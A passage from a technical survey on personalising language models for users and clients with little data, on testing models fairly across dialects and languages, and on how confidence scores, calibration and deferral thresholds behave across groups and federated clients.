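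In the follow-up, DistilBERT's improvement over TextCNN on news rose from 0.091 with size weights to 0.237 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.174 at $\beta = 0.5$. The two new figures come from only two splits, while the first comes from five, and scores vary a lot between splits. Naseer and colleagues draw no conclusion from the new figures. It is still unclear whether inverse-size weighting helps, though the mild version did better than the strong one in both studies.

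### Personalising a generative model with eight numbers

A private LoRA adapter can have millions of parameters, far more than can be estimated from a short user history. One remedy is to learn most of the adaptation from other users and fit only a few numbers for each new user. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, first checked whether users' adapters have enough in common for this to work. They trained adapters separately for many users and looked for recurring directions. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, captured 54–68% of the size of the updates for users left out of the search, compared with 0.8% for random directions.

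Their method, LINEUP, builds on this:

1. Many existing users jointly train a bank of small adapter components.
2. A new user's history selects the components that seem relevant, and each query then sets their weights. This step needs no training on the new user's data.
3. A code $c$ of eight numbers corrects what remains. It shifts the model's activations at layer $l$ by an amount proportional to $V_l c$, where all users share the matrix $V_l$. The method guesses the code from the user's history and then refines it on examples from that history.

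LINEUP beat the private adapters, which had 4.19 million parameters per user, on all six tasks. The tasks included classification, predicting ratings and writing text. LINEUP also beat a model whose prompt included items retrieved from the user's history. Sui and colleagues report that the advantage remained when users had little history.

The outlook is less clear for unusual users. The shared parts come from other people, and the results are averages over users who differ in preferences, not dialect. In one of the preliminary tests, a shared eight-dimensional space kept only 29–35% of the useful correction that a user's own history provided. Someone whose language resembles nobody else's could lose even more of it.

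Other methods skip training on the new user. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes one in which a language model summarises the user's history and a second network turns the summary into a LoRA adapter. *PersonalLLM* (2024) proposes using a small amount of feedback to find similar users and drawing on their past interactions. A company with one central database could do that, but a hospital in a federation usually can't look up another hospital's records.

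### Examples and retrieval in a dialect

A client with too little data to train on can still put examples in the prompt. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* tested this by asking Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to define Mainz dialect words in Standard German. The prompt contained between 1 and 50 other dialect words with their definitions. The researchers chose these examples either at random or by how similar their spelling was to the word being defined, since many dialect words follow regular patterns, such as infinitives that end in "-ele" where Standard German has "-en". Every variant did better than a prompt without examples. But it is much easier to illustrate with examples how to define single words than how to understand a patient's account of an illness.

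With dialect, retrieval may also miss relevant documents because the spelling differs. *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026) addresses this by adding dialect spellings to Standard German search terms. A classifier learns from word pairs which dialect forms match which German ones. It reached an average F1 score of 0.52 with 8,000 training pairs. With 40% of the data, about 32,000 pairs, it reached 0.56 and beat the language model Mistral.

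The added spellings improved keyword search in all five dialects tested. The improvement was especially clear for Rhine Franconian, which includes the Mainz dialect and had the fewest documents and queries. With so few queries, the size of the gain is uncertain, but the improvement is encouraging for a client with a small collection. The list of spellings can come from public dictionaries rather than patients' notes, so clinics could share it freely. The list has gaps, since only about half of the German queries contained a word with a known dialect spelling.

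These searches used Standard German queries to find documents in dialect. A clinic would often need the reverse, using a patient's message in dialect to find a medical guideline in Standard German. The same word pairs should help there too, but the experiment did not test whether finding the right page led a language model to give better answers.

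## Testing a model group by group

A client with 20 records can spare only two or three for testing, which is too few to show reliably how well a model works there. Small groups of people within large clients can also have too few test records. Findings that a model is fair or unfair therefore depend heavily on how researchers summarise the scores and how many test questions they use for each score.

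### What the usual summaries miss

Suppose ten clients test three models. Model A gets 86% at nine clients and 46% at the tenth. Model B gets 92% at five clients and 72% at the other five. Model C gets 60% at all ten.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82% | 82% | 60% |
| Worst client | 46% | 72% | 60% |
| Tenth percentile | 82% | 72% | 60% |
| Standard deviation | 12 points | 10 points | 0 |
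| Gap between best and worst | 40 points | 20 points | 0 |

A and B have the same mean and nearly the same standard deviation, although A fails one client badly. C is worse than B for every client and worse than A for all but one, even though it looks perfect by standard deviation and gap.

The tenth percentile is meant to be the score that a tenth of the clients fall below. With ten clients, the default rule in common software gives nine tenths of the weight to the second-worst score, so A's failure barely affects the result. Naseer and colleagues report the tenth percentile next to the minimum because the lowest of ten scores is noisy. The tenth percentile would be a better substitute for the minimum with a hundred clients.

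Personal models can produce results like A's. In experiments that did not involve language models, *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) found that one personalised method averaged 87.6% but gave its worst client only 55.3%. Some measures with "fairness" in their name would not detect this unevenness. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (2025) measures client fairness partly by the average gap between clients' accuracies and 100%. This equals 100% minus the mean accuracy, so A and B would get the same score.

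Relative measures can also rank a weak model as one of the most even. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in up to 63 languages. One of their measures was the standard deviation across languages divided by the mean. On tests of knowledge and understanding, Sarvam-30B was the second most even model by this measure but had the lowest average score, 0.354. The most even model, the largest Qwen, still had a gap between its best and worst languages of about a third of its mean.

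### How chance creates a worst client

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent test questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, 50 questions give a standard error of 6.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%.

Suppose ten clients each test the model on 50 questions, and its true accuracy is 70% at all of them. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest score would be about 60%, ten points below the mean, by chance alone. The highest would be about 80%, and the federation would report a 20-point gap that doesn't exist. With 1,000 questions per client, the lowest score would be about two points below the mean.

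Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common measures of disparity, including gaps, ratios and variances, are all too high for this reason. The error grows when researchers divide the same test set into more groups. A model that is equally accurate for everyone would look less fair across 100 languages than across 10 age groups.

For the variance there is a simple correction. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error for group $k$ of $K$ groups, then

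$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

If ten clients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and each score has a standard error of 6.5, subtracting the error variance leaves about $64 - 42 = 22$, so the true standard deviation is about 4.7 points.

Error bars for this figure need a second correction. They are usually calculated with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the figure each time. Because the results already contain sampling noise, redrawing adds the same amount again. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally good groups, 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero without the second correction, but did so more than 99% of the time with it. On real census data, a model appeared to recognise high earners at different rates across races and age groups, but the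 differences were no longer statistically significant after the correction.

None of this identifies which client is worst off. Testing the lowest-scoring client again on fresh questions is a practical check. If its low score was due to chance, the new score should be closer to the mean.

Adding test questions doesn't remove the random variation that comes from how the training data is split. Naseer and colleagues scored every client on the same large test set, but in one setting the worst client's score still varied by more than 0.25 between random splits of that data, which is larger than most of the effects they were looking for.

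The standard-error formula also fails on very small tests. If a model gets ten out of ten right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 72% to 100% for the same result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, where they tend to be much too narrow.

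### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. It also works for one model and two groups. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate sets of questions, each group needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two constants set the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 questions per group. With only 50 questions per group, accuracy would have to drop from 80% to about 55% for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

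Testing the model on the same questions in SAE and AAE reduces the number of questions needed. A hard question is usually hard in both versions, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. If the two sets of results have correlation $\rho$, the numerator of the sample-size formula shrinks by $2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$. At a correlation of 0.5, about 550 pairs are enough.

Real dialect pairs can reduce the number needed even further. In Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, the correlation works out at about 0.8, which would lower the requirement to about 220 pairs. But the loss they found was only 2.3 points, and detecting a loss that small would take about 1,300 pairs. Most clinics have far fewer messages than that, and the messages don't come in matched pairs. However, a clinic can always make a paired comparison of two models by giving both the same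 AAE messages, for instance to see whether local adaptation made performance worse.

Asking each question several times also helps when the model's answers vary. In a paired test with 198 questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. However, repetition can't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

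Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that for a reading test with many questions per passage, the true standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. A hospital with 200 notes from 40 patients should expect a similar problem, because notes from the same patient are related.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a planned test, follows this advice. It will have 180 hidden translation items each for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related varieties spoken in Namibia. It will rank systems on the full 180 and treat results for individual grammatical phenomena, which have about nine items each, only as hints about where a system fails.

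### Telling language gaps from noise

Score differences between whole languages are often too large for chance to explain. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) measured the noise in four models' question-answering scores by resampling both the questions and the models' answers. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.7 to 1.5 points within a language and 5 to 12 points between languages.

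Uppadhyay and colleagues test for systematic gaps in another way:

1. For each of 15 benchmarks, each of the seven models ranks the languages by its own scores.
2. The Friedman test checks whether the rankings agree more than they would by chance. Kendall's $W$ measures the agreement, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings.
3. Dunn's test then compares the five classes of language resources from Joshi and colleagues' scale, after adjusting the scores for the difficulty of each benchmark.

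Agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of 0.73. The published p-values seem to be based on the wrong degrees of freedom, six (the number of models minus one) instead of the number of languages minus one. With the correct degrees of freedom, the weakest result's p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.017 and all the others stay below 0.001, so the conclusion holds.

The Friedman test can't rule out noise that affects all seven models alike. They answer the same questions, so a badly translated or unusually hard set in one language would lower all their scores and look like agreement between the models. The pattern across resource classes is better evidence because it recurs on many benchmarks.

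| Task | Class 1 (Scraping-Bys) | Class 2 (Hopefuls) | Class 3 (Rising Stars) | Class 4 (Underdogs) | Class 5 (Winners) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.680 |
| Reasoning | 0.382 | 0.497 | 0.527 | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| Overall | 0.421 | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.604 | 0.696 |

All ten comparisons between classes were statistically significant for both kinds of task. From class 1 to class 5, scores rose by 87% in reasoning and 57% in understanding, so the paper's description of scores as nearly doubling in both is accurate only for reasoning. The p-values are probably too small, because each language is counted once for every model and benchmark. Scores also rose from each class to the next for every model on understanding and for five of the seven on reasoning, which is more convincing than the p-values.

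In a statistical analysis that separated the effects of language, model and benchmark, the typical difference between languages was 8 to 9 points. Known features such as script, language family and resource class accounted for 79% of the variance between languages in understanding and 92% in reasoning. But particular models still scored about five points higher or lower in particular languages than these features predicted. So a client can't work out its model's accuracy from the language's resource class, and the classes don't cover dialects.

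### Rewriting a test in dialect

To test a dialect, researchers can rewrite existing questions by rule, pay speakers to rewrite them, or start from what speakers have said. Rewriting by rule is cheapest. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents 189 rules for 50 English dialects, based on an atlas of grammatical features compiled by linguists. The resulting program generated Pan and colleagues' dialect questions. For Singaporean English, one rule turns "The boy was scolded by his teacher" into "The boy give his teacher scold". The program applies pervasive features every time, moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30%.

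Seventy-two native speakers checked the output. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, all were right more than 81% of the time, and 55 were always right. But errors add up when several rules change one sentence. Whole questions were correct 82.7% of the time in Chicano English and only 66.1% in Indian English, which has more features. Only one of the recruited speakers spoke urban AAE, so the AAE rules were checked much less than the total of 72 suggests.

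Human rewriting costs more but includes vocabulary and phrasing that the rules leave out, which may be why AAE speakers' versions lowered models' accuracy more in the ReDial tests. However, few patients write the way exam questions are worded, even after the questions are rewritten.

Having a language model write the test is riskier. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to speak as African Americans in an interview and compared the results with real interviews. The real interviewees used "ain't" 85 times per 10,000 sentences, while Gemma 2 used it 254 times and GPT-4o-mini less than once. The prompt did not explicitly ask for African American English, which may explain GPT-4o-mini's low figure. The models' interviews also repeatedly mentioned gangs, poverty and absent fathers.

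### What recorded conversations add

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) used 100 five-turn excerpts from real interviews in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of more than 200 recordings with transcripts. They chose only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and knew the speaker well, since people often shift towards standard English with strangers.

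A linguist marked five grammatical features, such as "she fun" for "she is fun", in 100 excerpts and found none of them in 37. Real African American English therefore uses these features much less often than text from a program that inserts them wherever it can, so a model often has to recognise the dialect from little evidence.

Models often flagged dialect features that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and GPT-4.1 mini found nearly all the real cases of a missing "-s" ("when he come down here"), but more than three quarters of the excerpts they flagged did not contain one. Gemini reached an F1 score of 0.91 with reasoning and a prompt it had written itself.

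The models then had to write the next turn. Only 5.0–7.5% of their turns contained any of the five features, compared with 14% of the speakers' real turns. Reasoning made Gemini better at detecting AAE but less likely to write it. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the classifier that counted the features was trained on CORAAL and may detect them more easily in real interviews than in generated text. The models also worked from a one-line standard English summary of the turn, which could have pushed them towards standard English.

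The linguist was not an AAE speaker, and no second person checked the labels. The recorded speech has no SAE version to compare it with and no correct answer to score against, so this test can't measure how much accuracy a model loses in AAE. Matched questions can measure that loss but are less natural, so a thorough evaluation needs both kinds of test.

### Identifying the dialect

*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) tested whether models can identify a dialect and choose a reply that suits it. It covered nine national varieties of English, including Irish, Nigerian and Canadian, but not AAE. Native speakers, linguists where possible, checked the rewriting rules. They agreed with the atlas's ratings of how common a feature is only 34% of the time. For some dialects, they thought a chatbot should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features, even when its users use them. A test that rewards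 a model for sounding as dialectal as possible may therefore reward something speakers dislike.

The best of 17 models scored about 70% on both tasks. All 17 scored below 40% on Canadian English, which they often misidentified as American. Some scores overstate the models' ability, because short dialogues often fit several dialects and guessing a common one raises the score. On the version with the most dialect grammar, always answering "British" scored higher than every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

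Fine-tuning raised accuracy on synthetic one-turn dialogues from about 30% to about 90%. On real texts from six countries, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 38.9% to 58.3%, so the synthetic test greatly overstates the improvement.

Identifying a customer's dialect can help a model interpret an order for "red pants", because "pants" means underwear in British English. But a model may understand a message without being able to name its dialect, and these tests do not measure whether models that misidentify a dialect also give worse answers.

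### Clients that can't share their test data

Naseer and colleagues could score every client on one shared test set because their clients were simulated. Hospitals usually can't pool patient notes for training or testing. Instead, each hospital can test the model locally and send the server its counts of correct answers and total answers for each group.

Pooling results across hospitals helps with small groups. If ten hospitals each have 50 AAE notes and the model is 70% accurate, the standard error falls from 6.5 points for a single hospital to about 2 points for all ten combined. The pooled score can still hide one hospital where the model fails, and scores may differ between hospitals because some have harder cases. Small counts also threaten privacy. If a clinic's test includes only one AAE speaker, the number of correct answers for that group reveals whether the model was right about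 that person. Withholding small counts would protect the patient but remove the smallest clinics from the results.

### Missing labels and overlapping groups

Most records don't state a person's dialect, so a client may use a classifier to guess it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages are in African American English (AAE), and a model is right on 70% of those and 80% of the rest. If the classifier finds 80% of the AAE messages but also wrongly flags 10% of the others, the flagged group contains 800 AAE messages and 900 others. The model is right on 75.3% of the flagged messages and 79.8% of the unflagged ones, so the measured gap is 4.5 points, although the true gap is 10.

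The gap can also look too large if the classifier mostly finds messages with many dialect features and those are also the ones the model misreads. Using the classifier's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels doesn't solve the problem unless those probabilities are accurate. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) therefore proposes calculating a plausible range for the error.

Groups also overlap, and the combinations can be small. If 5% of a clinic's 10,000 messages are in AAE, half of those are from women, and a fifth of the women's messages are from women over 65, only 50 messages remain. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving such groups out of the analysis can marginalise them further. A statistical model can make a small group's estimate less noisy by pulling it towards the average. But if the language model performs unusually badly for that group, this will make it look better than it is.

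Guessing someone's group from their language can also harm them. The guess can be wrong, since some AAE speakers are not African American and some African Americans do not speak AAE. If the guess ends up in the model's prompt, it can change how the model treats the person, as shown in the German dialect experiments. De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking a model to match a speaker's dialect increased stereotyping.

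It is safer to ask volunteers to describe their own speech, use the answers only for testing and keep them out of the prompts. A single clinic may struggle to find several hundred volunteers, but ten clinics that combine their counts would need only a few dozen each.

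## Confidence and deferral across languages and clients

A client may know that its model is right 70% of the time and still not know which answers to trust. If the model gives a confidence score with each answer, the client can act on the high-confidence answers and defer the rest, passing them to a nurse, a clerk or another system. Deferral could protect the groups that a model serves badly, but only if the model's confidence is low when its answers are wrong.

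### Where a confidence score comes from

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared three common signals on multiple-choice questions:

- **Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Grimbly took the probabilities of the option letters as the first token and rescaled them to sum to one. Not every commercial service gives access to these numbers.
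- **Stated confidence** is a figure that the model writes when the prompt asks for one, such as "80%".
- **Agreement between samples** is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. Grimbly drew ten answers per question with some randomness.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) also tested separate models that learn to predict whether an answer is right, and scores computed from the language model's internal activations.

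### Calibration, ranking and deferral

A confidence signal can fail in three separate ways. It can be badly calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are not right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

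Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 90% and 80% of them are right, while another 40 have an average confidence of 50% and 45% of them are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

A model's confidence can also rank answers badly. AUROC measures the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

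Finally, a model's confidence can be of little use for deciding when to defer. This is measured by the answer rate, which is the share of questions the model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, before its error rate passes a set limit.

A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A model that reports 99% confidence on its right answers and 98% on its wrong ones ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. Even with perfect calibration and ranking, a model that is right on only a tenth of the questions can safely answer little more than a tenth of them.

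A confidence score can also have a good AUROC because it tracks how hard the questions are, even if it can't assess the answers. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that reflected only question difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from each of two groups, and the client accepts every answer above one confidence threshold.

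| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 500 |
| Right answers above the threshold | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong answers above the threshold | 40 | 150 |
| Answer rate | 74% | 35% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 94.6% | 57.1% |

Deferral raises overall accuracy from 65% to 82.6% and improves accuracy for each group, but it widens the gap between them from 30 to 37.5 points. Group B also waits for a human far more often, and often needlessly, because 60% of its correct answers fall below the threshold, compared with 12.5% of group A's.

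If $t$ is the share of right answers above the threshold and $f$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$\left(\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\right)_{\text{answered}} = \left(\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\right)_{\text{all}} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The ratio of right to wrong answers rises from 4 to 17.5 for group A, because $t/f$ is $0.875/0.2$, but only from 1 to 1.33 for group B, because $t/f$ is $0.4/0.3$. If confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well for B as for A, B's accuracy on answered questions would be 81.4%, and the gap would shrink to 13 points. B's answer rate would still be only 54%, because it has fewer right answers to begin with.

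Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020) found that deferral can widen accuracy gaps in this way while average accuracy improves, so the harm is easy to miss without separate figures for each group. Deferral could still work well for models that were equally accurate for all groups beforehand. Jones and colleagues trained such models with group distributionally robust optimisation, which applies the minimax objective to groups, according to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023). Their study measured accuracy and left the harm from unequal answer rates to later work.

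### The same threshold in many languages

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured those answer rates for three commercial decision models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list. They gave each model 1,000 voice-assistant requests, such as asking for the time, in 51 languages. The models had to pick the user's intent from 59 options, and the confidence threshold was 0.9.

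OpenAI's gpt-6-luna cleared the threshold on 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Unlike group B, speakers of these languages were harmed by waiting and rarely got wrong answers. Among answered requests, none of the three models had an error rate above 8.2% in any language. Even when a model classified a request correctly in both English and the other language, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

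Calibration error would not have revealed this for gpt-6-luna, whose ECE did not differ detectably between English and any other language. A model can be less confident in one language and still be perfectly calibrated if it is also less accurate in that language. Separate thresholds did not solve the problem either. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to allow 5% errors, the answer rate in English was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages.

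Translating each request into English before classifying it reduced the gap at the 0.9 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With separate thresholds set to give 5% errors, English still led by 7 to 14 points. The test requests had been translated from English, so translating them back may be unusually easy. Requests that speakers of 16 African languages had written themselves cleared the threshold 25 to 33 points less often than human translations of those requests into English.

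A shared confidence threshold can also let more errors through. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open decision models with 26 to 57 billion parameters in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on answered questions in English gave 90% in Tamil, so the error rate doubled. A separate threshold for Tamil restored 95% accuracy, but the models then answered only 60% of questions, compared with 85% in English.

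Setting a separate threshold also takes labelled examples. In Du and colleagues' tests, 50 examples per language gave 93.7% accuracy on new questions and 200 gave 94.7%, against a target of 95%. These are averages, and individual languages can miss the target by more. In Yao and colleagues' study, error rates under thresholds set with 83 labelled requests per language exceeded the 5% limit about half the time. Guaranteeing an error rate takes even more labelled examples.

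### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly tested languages in which models do much worse. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option questions per language, professionally translated from MMLU. Most results cover seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families. Grimbly left out three models adapted to African languages because they scored no better than chance even in English.

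The seven models answered about 69% of the questions correctly in English and 35% in the African languages. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Lower accuracy alone does not explain this gap, because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers to wrong ones. When Grimbly randomly discarded right English answers until the accuracies matched, the gap in AUROC barely changed.

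But the questions are also harder for the models in African languages, and on hard questions in any language, confidence may be a poor guide to which answers are right. To test this, Grimbly rated each English question's difficulty by how often 5,226 other models had got it wrong, then changed which English questions were in the comparison.

| English questions compared | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
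|---|---|---|
| All | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.101 to −0.001 |
| All, with extra weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 to +0.057 |
| Equal English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

Matching the accuracies almost eliminates the gap, but only because confidence is nearly useless on the hardest English questions too, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the hardest tenth. For the last row, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty, compared the languages within each level and averaged the results. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the measure of difficulty and the weights for the levels.

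That still doesn't prove that the models are worse at judging their own answers in African languages. They were also less accurate in those languages at almost every level, and the AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. A question's difficulty in English is also a poor guide to its difficulty in the African languages, since the correlation in accuracy on the same question was only 0.35. The cause makes little difference to a clinic choosing a threshold, though. Its patients will send it all their questions, so the relevant figure is the raw AUROC of 0.60.

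The other signals were no better. In the African languages, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for token probability on the same questions. It was also worse calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43, although the two signals had equal ECE in English. The accuracy gap between English and the African languages grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

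### Answering 7.6% of the questions

Grimbly then measured the share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its English error rate. The share was 7.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 10.4%. Swahili had the highest share, at about 20%, and most of the languages were below 10%.

The limit was not strict, since the models got about 31% of the English questions wrong. Grimbly also chose the thresholds already knowing the answers, so a clinic that had to set them in advance could do worse.

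Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. Let $e$ be a model's accuracy in English and $a$ its accuracy in the African language. If the model ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could give all its right answers and then add wrong ones until the share of right answers fell to $e$. Its answer rate would be $a/e$, or about $0.35/0.69 = 51\%$ (Grimbly's exact figure is 50.8%). Poor ranking explains the remaining drop from 50.8% to 7.6%.

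Recalibration can't recover that loss. Grimbly used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $u$ and $v$ for each model and language on held-out answers and replaces each confidence $c$ with

$$c' = \sigma\big(u \cdot \mathrm{logit}(c) + v\big), \qquad u > 0$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. This recalibration lowered the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But because $u$ is positive, it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. The 50 most confident answers are the same as before, with the same mistakes, and this holds for a group of any size. So neither this recalibration nor any other that preserves the ranking can change the largest group of answers that stays within the error limit.

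Recalibration is still worth doing when several languages share a threshold. The models were heavily overconfident in the African languages, so a threshold of 0.8 would let many wrong answers through. After recalibration, the same threshold would stop most of them but also send nearly all the questions to a human.

A higher answer rate requires better answers or a signal that better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Drawing 40 samples per question instead of 10 raised AUROC by at most 0.024 in the three models tested. Machine-translating the questions into English helped more. It raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06, and closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty.

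The 7.6% doesn't predict how the best current models would perform, because all the models that Grimbly tested are small by today's standards. The commercial models in Yao and colleagues' study classified 53–69% of the natively written African requests correctly, choosing from at most 59 options, and answered 33–48% of them at a threshold of 0.9.

### Does the task matter more than the language?

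Imam (2026) reports a result in *Zuse* that seems to contradict Grimbly's. Zuse is a family of three decision models for 27 European languages. Each model consists of a LoRA adapter and a small scoring component on a frozen Qwen model. Imam compared average confidence with accuracy on 400 matched reading and topic questions in each of 26 languages. For the largest model, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across languages, hardly more than the 1.4 points expected from sampling noise.

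Across 11 data sources, by contrast, the difference between confidence and accuracy ranged from 7 points of underconfidence to 9 points of overconfidence. All three models were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident in judging whether sentences were grammatical. Temperature scaling can't correct both, because it divides all the model's scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. Pooling the sources also made the miscalibration look smaller, because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancelled. The ECE was 0.016 for all the answers together but 0.035 when Imam averaged the ECEs of the individual sources.

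The studies conflict less than they seem to. Subtracting the noise from Imam's figure, as Lum and colleagues recommend, leaves a true standard deviation of about half a point. Du and colleagues found effects of about that size for European languages. In their study, overconfidence was higher than in English by 0.8 points in German and 0.9 in French and Spanish, but by 2.7 in Tamil and 3.5 in Swahili. With 400 questions per language, Imam could easily have missed the European differences. Imam also tested about 200 languages outside Europe but reported accuracy, not calibration, so those tests don't show whether the finding holds for low-resource languages.

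The task also matters. Du and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy in any language in topic classification, one of Imam's two matched tasks. Large calibration gaps appeared in particular combinations of task and language. Overconfidence grew by 11.6 points on safety questions in Swahili and by 8.4 on knowledge questions in Tamil, but by less than a point on reasoning questions overall. A company that adds Danish to a German system for sorting letters by topic can probably keep its existing calibration, but it needs new labelled examples if it adds Swahili or starts asking the German system about medicine.

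The two studies agree on deferral. In Imam's tests, the share of questions that a model could answer while keeping errors to 5% depended almost entirely on ranking quality, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across sources and models. The largest model judged Nordic grammar correctly 73% of the time but could answer only 8% of those questions within the 5% limit. Imam trained most versions only once, used the European tests to choose between them, and sells the finished models. These are reasons to replicate the work, although the agreement with Du and colleagues makes the calibration result more credible.

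### Confidence from personal adapters

Confidence scores can also be unreliable when a client fine-tunes its own adapter. After many passes over a few hundred examples, a model can fit them almost perfectly and become just as confident about new ones. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FLAME*, tested whether any federated design avoids this. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 12 clients, three for each of four English classification tasks. Their own design resembles FedLEASE, except that each client also trains its own adapter.

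| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter (federated averaging) | 73.6% | 0.212 | 0.079 |
| Local training only | 78.5% | 0.203 | not reported |
| FedDPA | 78.7% | 0.199 | 0.086 |
| FedLEASE | 79.0% | 0.208 | 0.086 |
| FLAME | 80.9% | 0.204 | 0.064 |

The methods differ by seven points in accuracy and hardly at all in calibration. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to something that all the designs share, which is that each produces a single best set of weights and ignores how uncertain those weights are. Their remedy is a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained adapter as the centre of a bell curve of plausible adapters:

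1. After training, the client runs its own examples through the model once more without changing any weights. For each of the adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$, it records the inputs $a$ and the gradients $\delta$ of the loss with respect to the outputs.
2. It averages the products $aa^\top$ into a matrix $\Omega$ and the products $\delta\delta^\top$ into a matrix $\Lambda$. Together they estimate how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in each direction.
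3. It combines them into a precision matrix, the inverse of the variance:

$$P = T\,(\Omega \otimes \Lambda) + \alpha I$$

Here $T$ is the number of local examples, and $\otimes$ (the Kronecker product) builds one large matrix from the two small ones. The number $\alpha$ limits how much the weights can vary where the data provide little information, and the client chooses $\alpha$ using its training data.

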